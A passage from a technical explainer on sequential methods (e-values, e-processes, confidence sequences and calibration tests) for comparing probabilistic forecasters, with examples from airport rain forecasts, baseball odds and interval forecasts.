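| Brussels | 1,703 | IDR over HCLR_ | 0.011 | 5 billion | over 100 |
| Brussels | 1,703 | HCLR over HCLR_ | 0.001 | 130 | 1.1 |
| Frankfurt | 1,809 | IDR over HCLR_ | 0.005 | 160 billion | 1.3 |
| Frankfurt | 1,809 | HCLR over HCLR_ | 0.003 | 2,400 | over 100 |
| London | 1,128 | IDR over HCLR_ | 0.004 | 15 | 0.3 |
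| London | 1,128 | HCLR over HCLR_ | 0.001 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Zurich | 1,621 | IDR over HCLR_ | 0.006 | 30,000 | 6.7 |
| Zurich | 1,621 | HCLR over HCLR_ | 0.002 | 62 | over 100 |

The strong-null values come from Henzi and Ziegel. Choe and Ramdas list smaller values for IDR over HCLR_ in London (1.4) and Zurich (26), but the same comparisons exceed 20 with either set of values.

For Frankfurt, Choe and Ramdas find overwhelming evidence that IDR beat HCLR_ at some point between 2012 and 2017. The e-value against the weak null is only 1.3, so they conclude that the data do not establish an advantage on average.

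IDR had the better mean score in Frankfurt, and Henzi and Ziegel's one-sided Diebold–Mariano test, which also concerns the average, gave a p-value of 0.021. The e-process for the weak null usually needs more data than such a fixed-sample test to reach the same conclusion, so its failure to reject isn't evidence that IDR had no average advantage.

The two e-values also come from different kinds of bets, so the gap between them reflects the bets as well as the hypotheses. For HCLR over HCLR_ in Zurich, the e-value against the weak null is larger, even though the weak null is harder to refute. Choe and Ramdas suggest that the tuning of their bets, or the way their e-process adapts to the variance, may explain this.

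For the same two methods in Brussels, the e-value against the strong null is 130, but the Diebold–Mariano p-value is 0.07. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the disagreement to the different hypotheses. An average advantage of 0.001 is too small to distinguish from noise in the mean score. The strong null, however, requires HCLR_ to be at least as good every day, and small pieces of evidence against that accumulate over 1,703 days.

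They also compared HCLR with HCLR_ only on days when the forecasts gave at least a 50% chance of unusually heavy rain. The null hypothesis was that HCLR_ is at least as good on all such days under every proper scoring rule. In Brussels, which had 116 such days, the e-value was 3,703. At the other three airports it was below 1, so there was no sign that adjusting the spread improved warnings there.

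### What a rejection means when performance changes

If a test correctly rejects the strong null, p was better than q on at least one occasion. If it correctly rejects the weak null, p was better on average over some period starting with the first forecast. With Choe and Ramdas's e-process, we can take that period to end when the e-process crossed its threshold. Neither result shows that p is better now.

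Suppose p has an expected advantage of 0.05 for the first 1,000 forecasts and an equal disadvantage afterwards. An analyst who rejects the weak null after 900 forecasts is right, and later data cannot change that, because the null is false if p is ahead on average at even one t. After 1,500 forecasts, p's average advantage is still 0.017, although p has been worse for the last 500. The average falls to zero after 2,000 forecasts and to −0.017 after 3,000. By then the mirror-image null, that q is never ahead on average, is also false, so an analyst could correctly reject both.

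Something similar happened in the Brussels data. Choe and Ramdas found IDR better than HCLR_ on average as early as 2012. The evidence was too weak to support that conclusion from late 2012 to late 2015, but became strong enough again in 2016. The 2012 rejection still stands, but someone choosing a method in 2014 would have wanted to know that the advantage had become uncertain.

For such decisions, Arnold and colleagues define the best forecasters at time t as those with the best average expected score up to t, so which forecasters are best can change over time. They simulated one forecaster with a constant bias, one that improved and one that got worse. The worsening forecaster had the best average up to step 153, the constant one from step 154 to 549, and the improving one from step 550. In their study of wind-gust forecasts, the procedure excluded some methods at first and readmitted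 them later. They point to changes in the underlying weather model and differences in how the methods adapted as explanations. A test of the strong null, or of the weak null over all times, would have missed this recovery.

None of these procedures predicts which forecaster will do better next. Choe and Ramdas distinguish between the claim that a forecaster "has done" better and the claim that it "is going to be" better, and their methods support only the first. The second needs an assumption about the future, such as a constant expected score difference. An analyst may have good reasons to assume this, but the test does not establish it.

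### When to test the strong null

If the expected score difference is the same at every step, as it is when the scores are independent and identically distributed, then Δ_t = δ_t and the two nulls are equivalent. An analyst who trusts this assumption can test the strong null and interpret a rejection as evidence of an average advantage.

The strong null also suits nested versions of one model, where p uses all of q's information and more. If p uses its information perfectly, p_t is the true probability given that information, and p's expected advantage in Brier score, given the same information, is (p_t − q_t)². This is never negative, so rejecting the strong null also establishes an advantage on average. Real models only approximate this. A larger model has more parameters to estimate and can do worse on some days, so HCLR's e-value of 130 in Brussels is good evidence that adjusting the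 spread sometimes helps, but weaker evidence that it helps on average.

Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test mainly for comparing a new method with an established benchmark. A rejection means that the new method beats the benchmark in at least some situations, which they call "a minimal requirement". A weather service could use the test to decide whether a new method deserves further study, but it would need to test average performance before replacing the old method.

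For unrelated forecasters, such as FiveThirtyEight and the betting odds, the strong null is rarely plausible. Each source probably has information that the other lacks, so each is likely to be better on some games. Rejecting the strong null would confirm what most people already believed, so the weak null is more useful to test.

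## Estimating the average score difference between two forecasters

An analyst comparing unrelated forecasters usually wants to know which one is better on average and by how much. Choe and Ramdas provide a confidence sequence for the average expected score difference Δ_t and an e-process for testing the weak null. Neither requires a model of the outcomes or the forecasters. The main requirement is a bound, known in advance, on the difference between the two scores.

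### The game

Choe and Ramdas describe the comparison as a repeated game with three players. Each round t has three steps:

1. Forecasters p and q announce their probabilities, p_t and q_t.
2. A player named Reality chooses the true probability r_t, which nobody else sees.
3. The outcome y_t is 1 with probability r_t and 0 otherwise, and everyone sees it.

Reality may choose r_t in any way, including in response to the forecasts and everything in earlier rounds. The game therefore covers seasons, trends, sudden breaks and outcomes that depend on the forecasts. Reality may also set r_t to 0 or 1, in which case the outcome is certain and the observed score difference equals the expected one.

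The estimate of Δ_t is the running average of the observed differences, Δ̂_t. Under the Brier score, the error in a single round is

δ̂_t − δ_t = 2(p_t − q_t)(y_t − r_t).

For forecasts of 70% and 50%, this is 0.4 × (y_t − r_t). Both forecasts and r_t are settled before the outcome, and y_t has mean r_t, so the error has an expected value of zero given everything settled by then. This holds for other scoring rules too, because δ_t is by definition the expected value of δ̂_t. The summed error

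S_t = (δ̂_1 − δ_1) + … + (δ̂_t − δ_t) = t(Δ̂_t − Δ_t)

is therefore a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value.

Lai and colleagues used the same martingale to get an interval for one fixed sample size, applying a central limit theorem that describes S_t at a single large t. Choe and Ramdas need a bound on the whole path of S_t. Ville's inequality gives such bounds, but only for processes that never go below zero, and S_t can be negative. They therefore apply the inequality to the capital of a gambler who bets on S_t.

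### An interval from the range of the scores

Brier scores lie between 0 and 1, so their differences lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, limits how fast a bet on such a quantity can grow. If a variable X has mean zero and stays within an interval of length w, then the expected value of exp(λX) is at most exp(λ²w²/8) for any λ. Here w = 2, so the limit is exp(λ²/2), and the process

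exp(λS_t − λ²t/2)

is a test supermartingale whatever Reality does. The same expression appeared earlier for normal observations with variance 1. The lemma shows that score differences between −1 and 1 are no more dangerous to a bettor than such observations.

By Ville's inequality, this capital reaches 2/α with probability at most α/2. Taking logarithms turns "the capital stays below 2/α" into an upper limit on S_t, and betting with −λ gives the matching lower limit. With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate Δ̂_t then stays within

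log(2/α)/(λt) + λ/2

of Δ_t at every t. The analyst has to fix λ in advance. For α = 0.05, the choice λ = 0.086 minimises this distance at t = 1,000, where it is also 0.086. That equals the half-width of the ordinary Hoeffding interval for one planned look, √(2 log(2/α)/t), so at the planned date the protection against other looks costs nothing. But the second term, λ/2, doesn't depend on t, so the interval can never become narrower than ±0.043, however many forecasts come in.

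### Averaging over bets

An analyst who does not know when the comparison will end can divide the starting capital among many values of λ and add up the results. If the analyst picks the weights in advance, the average is still a test supermartingale, and normal weights give it an exact formula. With mean zero and variance 1/ρ, the total capital is

√(ρ/(t + ρ)) × exp(S_t²/(2(t + ρ))).

The weights cover positive and negative bets equally, so this capital grows if S_t moves far from zero in either direction, and a single threshold of 1/α is enough. Setting the capital equal to 1/α and solving for S_t gives the normal-mixture boundary. Dividing it by t gives the half-width

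√[(t + ρ) × log((t + ρ)/(ρα²))]/t.

With ρ = 1, this is the formula given earlier for normal observations. A larger ρ puts more of the capital on small bets, which makes the interval wider at the start and narrower later. The table gives half-widths for α = 0.05 and ρ = 100.

| Forecasts | Fixed-time Hoeffding | Single bet, λ = 0.086 | Mixture, ρ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.472 | 0.366 |
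| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.011 |

The fixed-time column is valid for only one of its rows, which the analyst must pick before seeing the scores. The intervals in each of the other two columns are valid at all times simultaneously. The mixture interval is 12% wider than the fixed-time interval after 1,000 forecasts and 20% wider after 10,000.

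Many of the boundaries now in use come from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018). Stitching, an alternative to the mixture, splits time into periods of growing length and uses a different bet in each. A stitched interval eventually shrinks like √(log log t/t), compared with √(log t/t) for the mixture. The difference tends to matter only for samples larger than most analysts will ever have.

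### Using the observed variance

The Hoeffding-style sequence allows for every score difference to be as large as 1. Real differences are usually much smaller. For forecasts of 70% and 50%, the variance of the Brier difference is 0.16 × r_t(1 − r_t), which is at most 0.04. The empirical Bernstein sequence takes advantage of this by estimating the spread from the scores.

Before each outcome, the analyst guesses the next score difference. Choe and Ramdas use the average of the earlier differences as the guess, γ_t. The variance process adds up the squared errors of these guesses:

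V̂_t = (δ̂_1 − γ_1)² + … + (δ̂_t − γ_t)².

The bet pays for this observed variation instead of for the number of rounds. Its capital is

M_t(λ) = exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V̂_t), where ψ(λ) = [−log(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4 and 0 ≤ λ < 1/2.

For small λ, ψ(λ) is close to λ²/2, so V̂_t plays the role that t plays in the Hoeffding-style bet. If the differences lie in an interval of length c instead of 2, the penalty is [−log(1 − cλ) − cλ]/c², and λ can go up to 1/c.

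To show that M_t(λ) is a test supermartingale, we can start from an inequality that Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, attribute to Fan and coauthors. In the present notation it reads

exp(λ(δ̂_t − γ_t) − ψ(λ)(δ̂_t − γ_t)²) ≤ 1 + λ(δ̂_t − γ_t).

Now take the expected value of both sides, given everything settled before the outcome. The right side becomes 1 + λ(δ_t − γ_t), which is at most exp(λ(δ_t − γ_t)), since 1 + x never exceeds exp(x). Dividing both sides by that exponential replaces γ_t with δ_t in the first term on the left, and leaves

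expected value of exp(λ(δ̂_t − δ_t) − ψ(λ)(δ̂_t − γ_t)²) ≤ 1.

This is the factor by which M_t(λ) changes in round t, so the capital does not grow in expectation. The proof works for any guess between −1 and 1. A bad guess increases V̂_t and widens the interval but doesn't affect the error guarantee.

With a single λ, the half-width is [log(2/α) + ψ(λ)V̂_t]/(λt). As before, averaging over λ removes the floor on the half-width. Normal weights don't work here because λ must stay below 1/2 and the penalty ψ(λ) isn't quadratic. Choe and Ramdas instead use gamma-shaped weights from Howard and colleagues and compute the interval's limits numerically.

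Chugg and Ramdas get a simpler formula by exchanging the roles of the bet and the data in Fan's inequality, which makes the penalty quadratic in the bet. Their sequence is the narrowest closed-form one they have found for a changing mean, for samples of up to about a million. An older closed-form sequence by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas is narrower for the first 500 to 1,000 observations, but it assumes that the conditional mean never changes, which an analyst comparing forecasters can seldom rely on.

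### An e-process for the weak null

S_t contains the unknown expected differences, so nobody can compute M_t(λ). The test of the weak null uses a version without them:

E_t(λ) = exp(λ(δ̂_1 + … + δ̂_t) − ψ(λ)V̂_t).

The sum of the observed differences is S_t + tΔ_t, so E_t(λ) = M_t(λ) × exp(λtΔ_t). Under the weak null, Δ_t ≤ 0 at every t. Since λ ≥ 0, the factor exp(λtΔ_t) is at most 1, so E_t(λ) never exceeds the test supermartingale M_t(λ). This means E_t(λ) is an e-process.

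E_t(λ) need not be a supermartingale itself, since p may have an advantage in the next round. Comparing it with M_t(λ) still bounds its expected value at every stopping time, because p's earlier disadvantages must offset that advantage.

The argument requires the same λ in every round. If λ could vary, the exponent would contain the sum of λ_iδ_i, which can be positive when the sum of the δ_i is negative. That is why the earlier Sunday-only bets could not test the weak null. Averaging over λ is still valid because each share of the capital keeps its own λ throughout.

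Like the exponential form, the product of the factors 1 + λδ̂_t with a constant λ is an e-process for the weak null, by nearly the same argument. But the exponential form depends on the data only through two running sums, so an analyst can average it over λ or turn it into an interval without going back through every round.

We can compare the tests of the two nulls on the earlier eight-day record, in which p forecast 70%, q forecast 50% and the event happened on six days. The score differences add up to 0.48. With a first guess of zero, V̂_8 is 0.344, and λ = 0.25 gives E_8 = exp(0.12 − 0.017) = 1.11. The bet against the strong null reached 1.46. E_8 is lower partly because its test allows differences anywhere between −1 and 1, while these two forecasts can produce only +0.16 or −0.24. With the narrower range of 0.4, the analyst could choose λ = 0.8 and get 1.27.

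### Why each direction needs a threshold of 2/α

An analyst who doesn't know in advance which forecaster is better runs two e-processes, one on the differences δ̂_t and one on −δ̂_t, and rejects the corresponding null hypothesis when either reaches 2/α, or 40 at the 5% level. By Ville's inequality, each test has at most a 2.5% chance of a false rejection, so the chance of any false rejection is at most 5%. An analyst who decided beforehand to test only whether p is better can use the lower threshold of 20.

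On their own, the tests need the higher threshold only if the forecasters are exactly equal on average at every t. Otherwise at most one of the two weak nulls is true, so only one false rejection is possible. In a confidence sequence, however, the lower limit can be too high or the upper limit too low whatever the value of Δ_t, so each limit gets half of α. A test needs the same threshold of 2/α to agree with the confidence sequence.

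*e-Values for Real-Time Residential Electricity Demand Forecast Model Selection* (2024) uses this pair of tests, each at level α/2, to choose between forecasts of household electricity demand. It converts the score differences and their confidence limits back to watts, which lets readers judge whether a difference is large enough to matter.

### Abrupt changes

Choe and Ramdas simulated 10,000 rounds in which the true probability changed abruptly several times, and recorded each method's cumulative miscoverage, the share of runs in which its interval had missed Δ_t at least once so far. This share rose above the nominal 5% for the fixed-time interval of Lai and colleagues, but stayed below 5% throughout for the Hoeffding-style and empirical Bernstein sequences.

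To see how the intervals respond to a change, consider a simpler case in which p always forecasts 70% and q always forecasts 50%. The event has probability 0.8 for the first 2,000 rounds and 0.4 afterwards, so p's expected advantage is +0.08 per round before the change and −0.08 after it. The table gives approximate half-widths for the Hoeffding-style sequence, using the mixture with ρ = 100, and for the empirical Bernstein sequence, using a single bet of λ = 0.25.

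| Forecasts | Δ_t | Hoeffding half-width | V̂_t | Empirical Bernstein half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.080 | 0.069 | 51 | 0.012 |
| 4,000 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 154 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | −0.048 | 0.033 | 399 | 0.009 |

Using the observed variance makes the interval three to six times narrower. The change increases V̂_t because the average of the earlier differences is a poor guess for a while afterward. The guess is off by 0.16 just after round 2,000, and by round 10,000 these errors account for about 41 of the 399 in V̂_t. Without them, the final half-width would have been 0.0084 instead of 0.0092.

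The empirical Bernstein intervals after 2,000 and 10,000 rounds don't overlap, but both are correct because Δ_t moved from the first interval to the second. When the mean is constant, an analyst may keep only the values that lie in every interval so far, which can give a narrower interval. Doing that with Δ_t could leave no values.

### A decade of baseball forecasts

Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, again comparing FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from Las Vegas betting odds. The 95% empirical Bernstein interval for FiveThirtyEight's average advantage was about (−0.0027, −0.0006). The interval lies below zero, so the odds were better on average. The e-value against the null that the odds were no better was 2,979, above the threshold of 40.

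The betting odds' advantage is clear but small, about 0.0017 per game at the middle of the interval. If the odds had matched the true probability in every game, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have had a root-mean-square error of about 4 percentage points. The study doesn't explain the difference. The odds may have reflected news about injuries or line-ups that the statistical model lacked, but comparing scores cannot distinguish better information from better use of the same information.

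The Hoeffding-style sequence could not have detected this lead. With ρ = 100, its half-width after 25,165 games is 0.021, about 20 times that of the published interval. The published interval is narrower in large part because the two forecasters disagree so little. Given both forecasts for a game, their Brier score difference can take only two values, 2|p_t − q_t| apart. Using this range in Hoeffding's lemma replaces the number of games with the sum of the squared gaps between the forecasts. If the typical gap in the World Series table, 0.062, held for the whole decade, this sum would be about 97, and a mixture with ρ = 10 would give a half-width of 0.0012. That is close to the 0.001 that the empirical Bernstein sequence achieved without using the gaps.

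### Scores without limits

The logarithmic score has no lower bound, but an analyst can bound it by treating every forecast below 1% as 1% and every forecast above 99% as 99%. Score differences then lie between −4.6 and 4.6, and all the methods above apply after rescaling. After 10,000 forecasts, the Hoeffding-style half-width is 0.15 in units of the logarithmic score.

Truncation removes the distinction between small probabilities. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.1% chance does equally well by saying 0.1%, 1% or zero. Honest forecasts still have the best expected score, but so do some dishonest ones. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1% restores part of the distinction but widens the range to ±6.9. Truncation may be a poor choice for flood or default forecasts, where small probabilities matter most.

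Choe and Ramdas also consider Winkler's normalised score, which divides each score difference by the difference there would have been if the outcome had favoured p. For forecasts of 70% and 50%, the Brier differences of +0.16 and −0.24 become +1 and −1.5. The result never exceeds 1 but has no general lower bound. If p forecasts 99%, q forecasts 98% and the event doesn't happen, the normalised Brier difference is about −66. Without further limits on the forecasts, the one-sided argument can therefore show that p is worse than q, but not that p is better.

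Winkler's normalisation also changes what the analyst estimates, since a trivial disagreement can count as much as a large one. Suppose forecaster p gives 52% and forecaster q gives 50% for an event with a true probability of 60%. For the next event, p gives 90%, q gives 50% and the true probability is 66%. Averaged over the two events, the expected Brier difference is −0.014, which favours q, but the expected normalised difference is +0.025, which favours p. Both answers are valid, so an analyst should decide which one matters before looking at the scores.

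Forecasts of quantities such as prices or electricity loads raise the same problem in a different form. A forecaster may issue a 90% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The interval score is a penalty equal to the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. (Some authors also call this the Winkler score, although it is a different score.) The penalty has no upper limit because outcomes can be arbitrarily extreme. However, the difference between two forecasters' penalties is bounded, and the analyst knows the bounds once both forecasters have issued their intervals.

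Suppose p forecasts the interval from 10 to 20 and q forecasts 8 to 23. If the outcome lies in both intervals, p scores 5 higher because its interval is 5 units narrower. If the outcome is 30, p's penalty is 10 + 200 = 210 and q's is 15 + 140 = 155, so p scores 55 lower. An outcome of a million gives the same difference of −55, because p still misses by 3 units more than q.

*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) uses this fact to build an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence. It subtracts the known difference in interval widths from each score difference, so the variance process grows only when the outcome misses at least one interval. The limits may change from round to round, and the analyst need not assume anything about the distribution of the outcomes. In simulations with two equally good forecasters, the sequence wrongly excluded zero in at most 0.1% of runs.

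The gain over a Hoeffding-style sequence is larger when misses are rarer. In Coelho's simulations, the Hoeffding-style sequence needed 1.2 to 1.7 times as many rounds to tell the forecasters apart for 80% intervals, and 50 to 73 times as many for 99.5% intervals. When a 99.5% interval misses, the score difference can be very large. The Hoeffding-style sequence allows for a difference of that size in every round, so it needs many more rounds even though such misses seldom occur.

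Coelho also compared six forecasting methods on seven real data sets, which gave 105 pairs at each level. At the 80% level, the empirical Bernstein sequence found a difference in 70% of pairs and the Diebold–Mariano test in 82%. At the 99% level, the sequence found one in 18% and the test in 54%. Many of the test's extra findings may well be correct, but they were less reliable. When Coelho used only the first half of each data set, all 149 of the sequence's findings, across all levels, had the same sign as the average difference in the second half. At the 99% level, 90% of the Diebold–Mariano test's findings did. Coelho had tuned the forecasting methods on the whole period, so the second half was not entirely new data.

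*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) also uses the bounds on the interval-score difference, but rescales each difference to a common range so that standard methods for bounded scores apply. As with Winkler's normalisation, the result is then about the average rescaled difference, which can favour a different forecaster than the average original difference does.

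Score differences do not always have known limits. Banks forecast expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst few percent of days, together with the loss threshold that defines those days. Coelho shows that whenever two expected-shortfall forecasts differ, the score difference is unbounded in one direction. An analyst can still establish that the less cautious forecaster was worse on the days when it was less cautious. Without an assumption about extreme losses, no valid test can establish that it was better on those days, because a loss too rare to have appeared in the data could reverse the comparison.

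An asymptotic confidence sequence does not require bounded scores because it relies on a central limit theorem that holds over the whole sequence of observations. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced the idea for problems where exact guarantees are unavailable. In its simplest form, the interval is the normal-mixture interval multiplied by the estimated standard deviation of the score differences. According to *Comparing Forecasters and Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, 2023), the method requires slightly more than a finite variance when scores are independent and identically distributed. Choe and Ramdas suggest it for comparing forecasts with unbounded scores.

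An asymptotic confidence sequence gives up the guarantee for finite samples. Its definition requires only that some exact confidence sequence with the same centre exists and that the ratio of the two widths approaches 1 as data accumulate, however long that takes. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) warns against confusing such a sequence with an exact one that starts late. An exact sequence that starts at observation 500 limits the chance of any error from then on to α, while an asymptotic one has no such guarantee from observation 500 or any other particular time.

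Coelho's simulations show that this can go badly wrong when the scores depend on rare events. They compared two equally good forecasters, with monitoring from round 31 to round 4,000. For 80% intervals and normal outcomes, the asymptotic sequence excluded zero at some point in 2.5% to 4.8% of runs, within the nominal 5%. For 99% intervals, it excluded zero in 58% to 60% of runs with normal outcomes and 72% to 75% with heavier-tailed ones. Most errors came early, when few misses had occurred and the estimated standard deviation was far too small. At the final round alone, the error rate was at most 2.2% in runs of 1,000 rounds or more, but as high as 11.6% in runs of 250.

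## Monitoring calibration and forecasts made several steps ahead

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. A forecaster can outscore every rival and still be poorly calibrated. A calibration test needs only one forecaster, and its null hypothesis is that the forecaster's probabilities are right.

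### The probability integral transform

For a quantity such as temperature or inflation, a forecaster can state a whole probability distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that this distribution gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the forecast is normal with mean 20°C and standard deviation 2°C, and the temperature turns out to be 23°C, the PIT is 0.933. If the forecast distribution is correct, the outcome falls below its 10% point one time in ten and below its median half the time, so the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1. Some forecasts give positive probability to a single value, such as 40% to no rain. On a dry day, the analyst draws the PIT uniformly at random between 0 and 0.4, which keeps it uniform between 0 and 1 overall if the forecast is correct.

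A histogram of past PITs also shows what is wrong with a forecaster. The PITs pile up near 1 if outcomes keep landing above the forecasts, near both 0 and 1 if the forecasts are too narrow, and in the middle if they are too wide.

Uniform PITs do not guarantee a good forecast. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who knows the true distribution but distorts it. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to shift a copy of the true distribution up or down by one standard deviation, then issues an equal mixture of the original and the copy. The forecast is wrong every day, but the upward and downward errors cancel and the PITs are uniform. A calibration test therefore complements a comparison of scores but cannot replace it.

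### Betting on the shape of the PITs

Arnold and colleagues call one-step-ahead forecasts calibrated if each PIT is uniform given all earlier PITs. To bet against this null, the analyst chooses a probability density f on [0, 1] before seeing the outcome, then multiplies the capital by f(PIT). The uniform density is 1 on this interval, so f(PIT) is the likelihood ratio of f against the uniform, and the capital is a test martingale.

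The main version of the test takes f from the beta family,

f(z) = z^(a−1) × (1 − z)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area equal to 1. With a = b = 1 this is the uniform density, and other values produce the common shapes of miscalibration.

| a, b | What the bet assumes | Factor at PIT 0.05 | Factor at PIT 0.5 | Factor at PIT 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | Forecasts are too low | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
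| 0.5, 0.5 | Forecasts are too narrow | 1.46 | 0.64 | 1.46 |
| 2, 2 | Forecasts are too wide | 0.29 | 1.50 | 0.29 |

If a forecaster's standard deviation is 50% too large, the PITs roughly follow the beta density with a = b = 2. An analyst who bet on exactly that density would typically gain 13% per forecast and have 20 times the starting stake after about 24 forecasts.

In practice nobody knows the right a and b, so before each outcome the analyst fits them to all earlier PITs by maximum likelihood. A poor fit only slows the growth of the capital. Fits to two or three PITs are erratic, so Arnold and colleagues set the first ten factors to 1.

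PITs of exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment. They can come from rounding or from an outcome outside the range of the forecast distribution. The beta density is often zero or infinite at these points, and a single factor of zero would reduce the capital to zero permanently. Arnold and colleagues set the factor to 1 and leave such values out of the fit. This is valid because they have probability zero under the null, but it means that some of the forecaster's worst misses add no evidence against calibration. The choice can be defended because frequent zeros and ones make the miscalibration obvious without a test, provided the analyst reports how many there were.

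Weather services often issue an ensemble of m model runs instead of a distribution. The rank of the outcome among the runs, from 1 to m + 1, then replaces the PIT, with ties broken at random. Each rank has probability 1/(m + 1) under the null, so the factor is m + 1 times the probability that the bet assigned to the observed rank. With 20 runs, if the bet assigned the top rank a probability of 10% and that rank occurs, the factor is 2.1. The bet's probabilities come from a beta-binomial distribution, which can take the same shapes as the beta density. The warm-up for the beta-binomial bet lasts 20 observations, because fits that started after ten sometimes diverged in simulations.

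Some forecasters publish only a few quantiles, which give a lower and an upper bound on the PIT. The analyst can use an increasing density to bet that the lower bound is too high, and a decreasing density to bet that the upper bound is too low. The average of the two resulting factors is a valid factor for the combined null.

Arnold and colleagues compared their tests with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard fixed-sample test based on the largest gap between the observed and uniform cumulative frequencies. They simulated 360 forecasts with various errors in the mean and spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting bias, and the beta test was better at detecting a wrong spread. The beta test had the advantage of rejecting as soon as its e-value crossed 20. An analyst who looked only at the final e-value would have rejected less often than with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

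### When outcomes arrive several steps later

When a forecaster issues a forecast on Monday for Wednesday, Tuesday's outcome arrives before Monday's bet is settled, and it may reveal something about Wednesday that the forecaster could not have known. For forecasts made h steps ahead, Arnold and colleagues therefore require each PIT to be uniform only given the PITs from at least h steps earlier. PITs less than h steps apart may depend on each other in any way.

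Because of this dependence, the product can have an expected value above 1 even when the null is true. Consider an extreme case with h = 2, in which the PITs come in identical pairs (the first equals the second, the third equals the fourth, and so on) and different pairs are independent. The forecasts are calibrated by the definition above, so the null is true. An analyst who bets with a = b = 2 multiplies the capital by f(z)² over each pair, and the expected value of f(z)² is 1.2. After ten pairs the expected capital is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2.

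The remedy is to split the forecasts into h interleaved subsequences. With h = 3, these contain outcomes 1, 4, 7 and so on, outcomes 2, 5, 8 and so on, and outcomes 3, 6, 9 and so on. Within a subsequence, each bet is settled before the analyst places the next one, so the product of the factors has an expected value of at most 1. The analyst then averages the h products:

e_t = (product for subsequence 1 + … + product for subsequence h) / h.

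Multiplying the products together instead would bring back the original problem. Arnold and colleagues' version also fits a and b separately in each subsequence, so a longer horizon leaves less data for each fit.

e_t is an e-value on any date chosen in advance, but it isn't an e-process, because someone who watches every outcome can sometimes foresee how an open bet will end. In the example with identical pairs, suppose the analyst stops after the first outcome if its factor is below 1, and otherwise stops after the second. Stopping early avoids a loss that is already certain in the second subsequence. The expected value of e_t at this stopping time is 1.10.

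Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, simulated a similar failure. They used a test of randomness that is valid only if the decision to stop depends solely on certain statistics computed from the series. When they stopped at the first run of five zeros in the raw data, the test statistic averaged 1.39 under the null.

A weaker guarantee holds for lagged forecasts. For any stopping time τ, the expected value of e at time τ + h − 1 is at most 1 under the null. The analyst may decide to stop at any time, but must then include the outcomes of the next h − 1 steps, which settle every bet placed before τ. In the example, waiting one more day brings the expected value back to 1. By Markov's inequality, an analyst who waits and rejects if the value is then at least 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%. This bound is not guaranteed if the analyst rejects on the first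 day that e_t reaches 20.

### Rejecting without the wait

Arnold and colleagues also give a stricter rule that allows immediate rejection. The analyst records the highest value that each subsequence's product has reached so far, averages these h peaks, and rejects as soon as the average is at least e × log(h)/α, where e is about 2.718 and the logarithm is natural. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 60 for forecasts three steps ahead, 97 for six steps and 135 for twelve.

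The rule works because one divided by a subsequence's peak is a valid p-value, whatever else the analyst sees in the meantime. Vovk and Wang showed that multiplying the harmonic mean of the h p-values by e × log(h) gives a valid p-value, even if the p-values depend on each other in unknown ways. Here the harmonic mean is one divided by the average peak, which gives the threshold.

Henzi and Ziegel's earlier solution discounts e_t as if every open bet were about to lose as much as it can. If each bet in a score comparison can lose at most 45% of the capital, the discount factor is 0.55, which an analyst may accept. But if a beta density falls to zero at one end, the discount factor is zero and the test can never reject.

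The stricter rule produces a test, not an e-process that an analyst could average with other evidence later. To get an e-process, Choe and Ramdas shrink each subsequence's peak before averaging. One such function turns a peak E into (E − 1 − log E)/(log E)², so 100 becomes 4.5 and 10,000 becomes 118. If all subsequences had the same peak, that peak would have to be about 950 for the average to reach 20. Choe and Ramdas prove that any increasing function of the peak that works for every e-process must satisfy the same condition as this one, so some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The stricter rule is better for an analyst who only wants a test.

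### Comparing scores several steps ahead

Comparisons of two forecasters have the same difficulty. Choe and Ramdas judge each lagged forecast by its expected score given what the forecasters knew when they issued it, and they too split the forecasts into h subsequences. But here the split changes the hypothesis. Calibration requires every PIT to be uniform, so if a forecaster is calibrated, the null is true in every subsequence. The weak null concerns the average over all forecasts, and p can be behind overall but ahead in one subsequence. For example, if daily forecasts are made seven days ahead, each subsequence covers one day of the week, so a forecaster who is better only on Sundays is ahead in only one of the seven.

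Averaging the subsequences' e-processes therefore tests what Choe and Ramdas call the period-wise weak null, that p is not ahead on average in any subsequence. This null is stronger than the weak null but weaker than the strong null. Rejecting it shows that p was ahead on average in at least one subsequence, such as the Sundays.

For the weak null, Choe and Ramdas use the smallest of the h subsequences' values on a given date. We can check that this is valid using the geometric mean, which is never below the minimum. If all subsequences use the same bet size λ, each value is a test supermartingale multiplied by exp(λ × the sum of p's expected advantages in that subsequence). In the geometric mean, these sums combine into p's total expected advantage, which is at most zero under the weak null. The geometric mean of the h values is then at most that of the h supermartingales, which is at most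 their average. The same wait of h − 1 steps applies. By the same argument, an analyst could use the geometric mean instead, which is larger and so gives more power.

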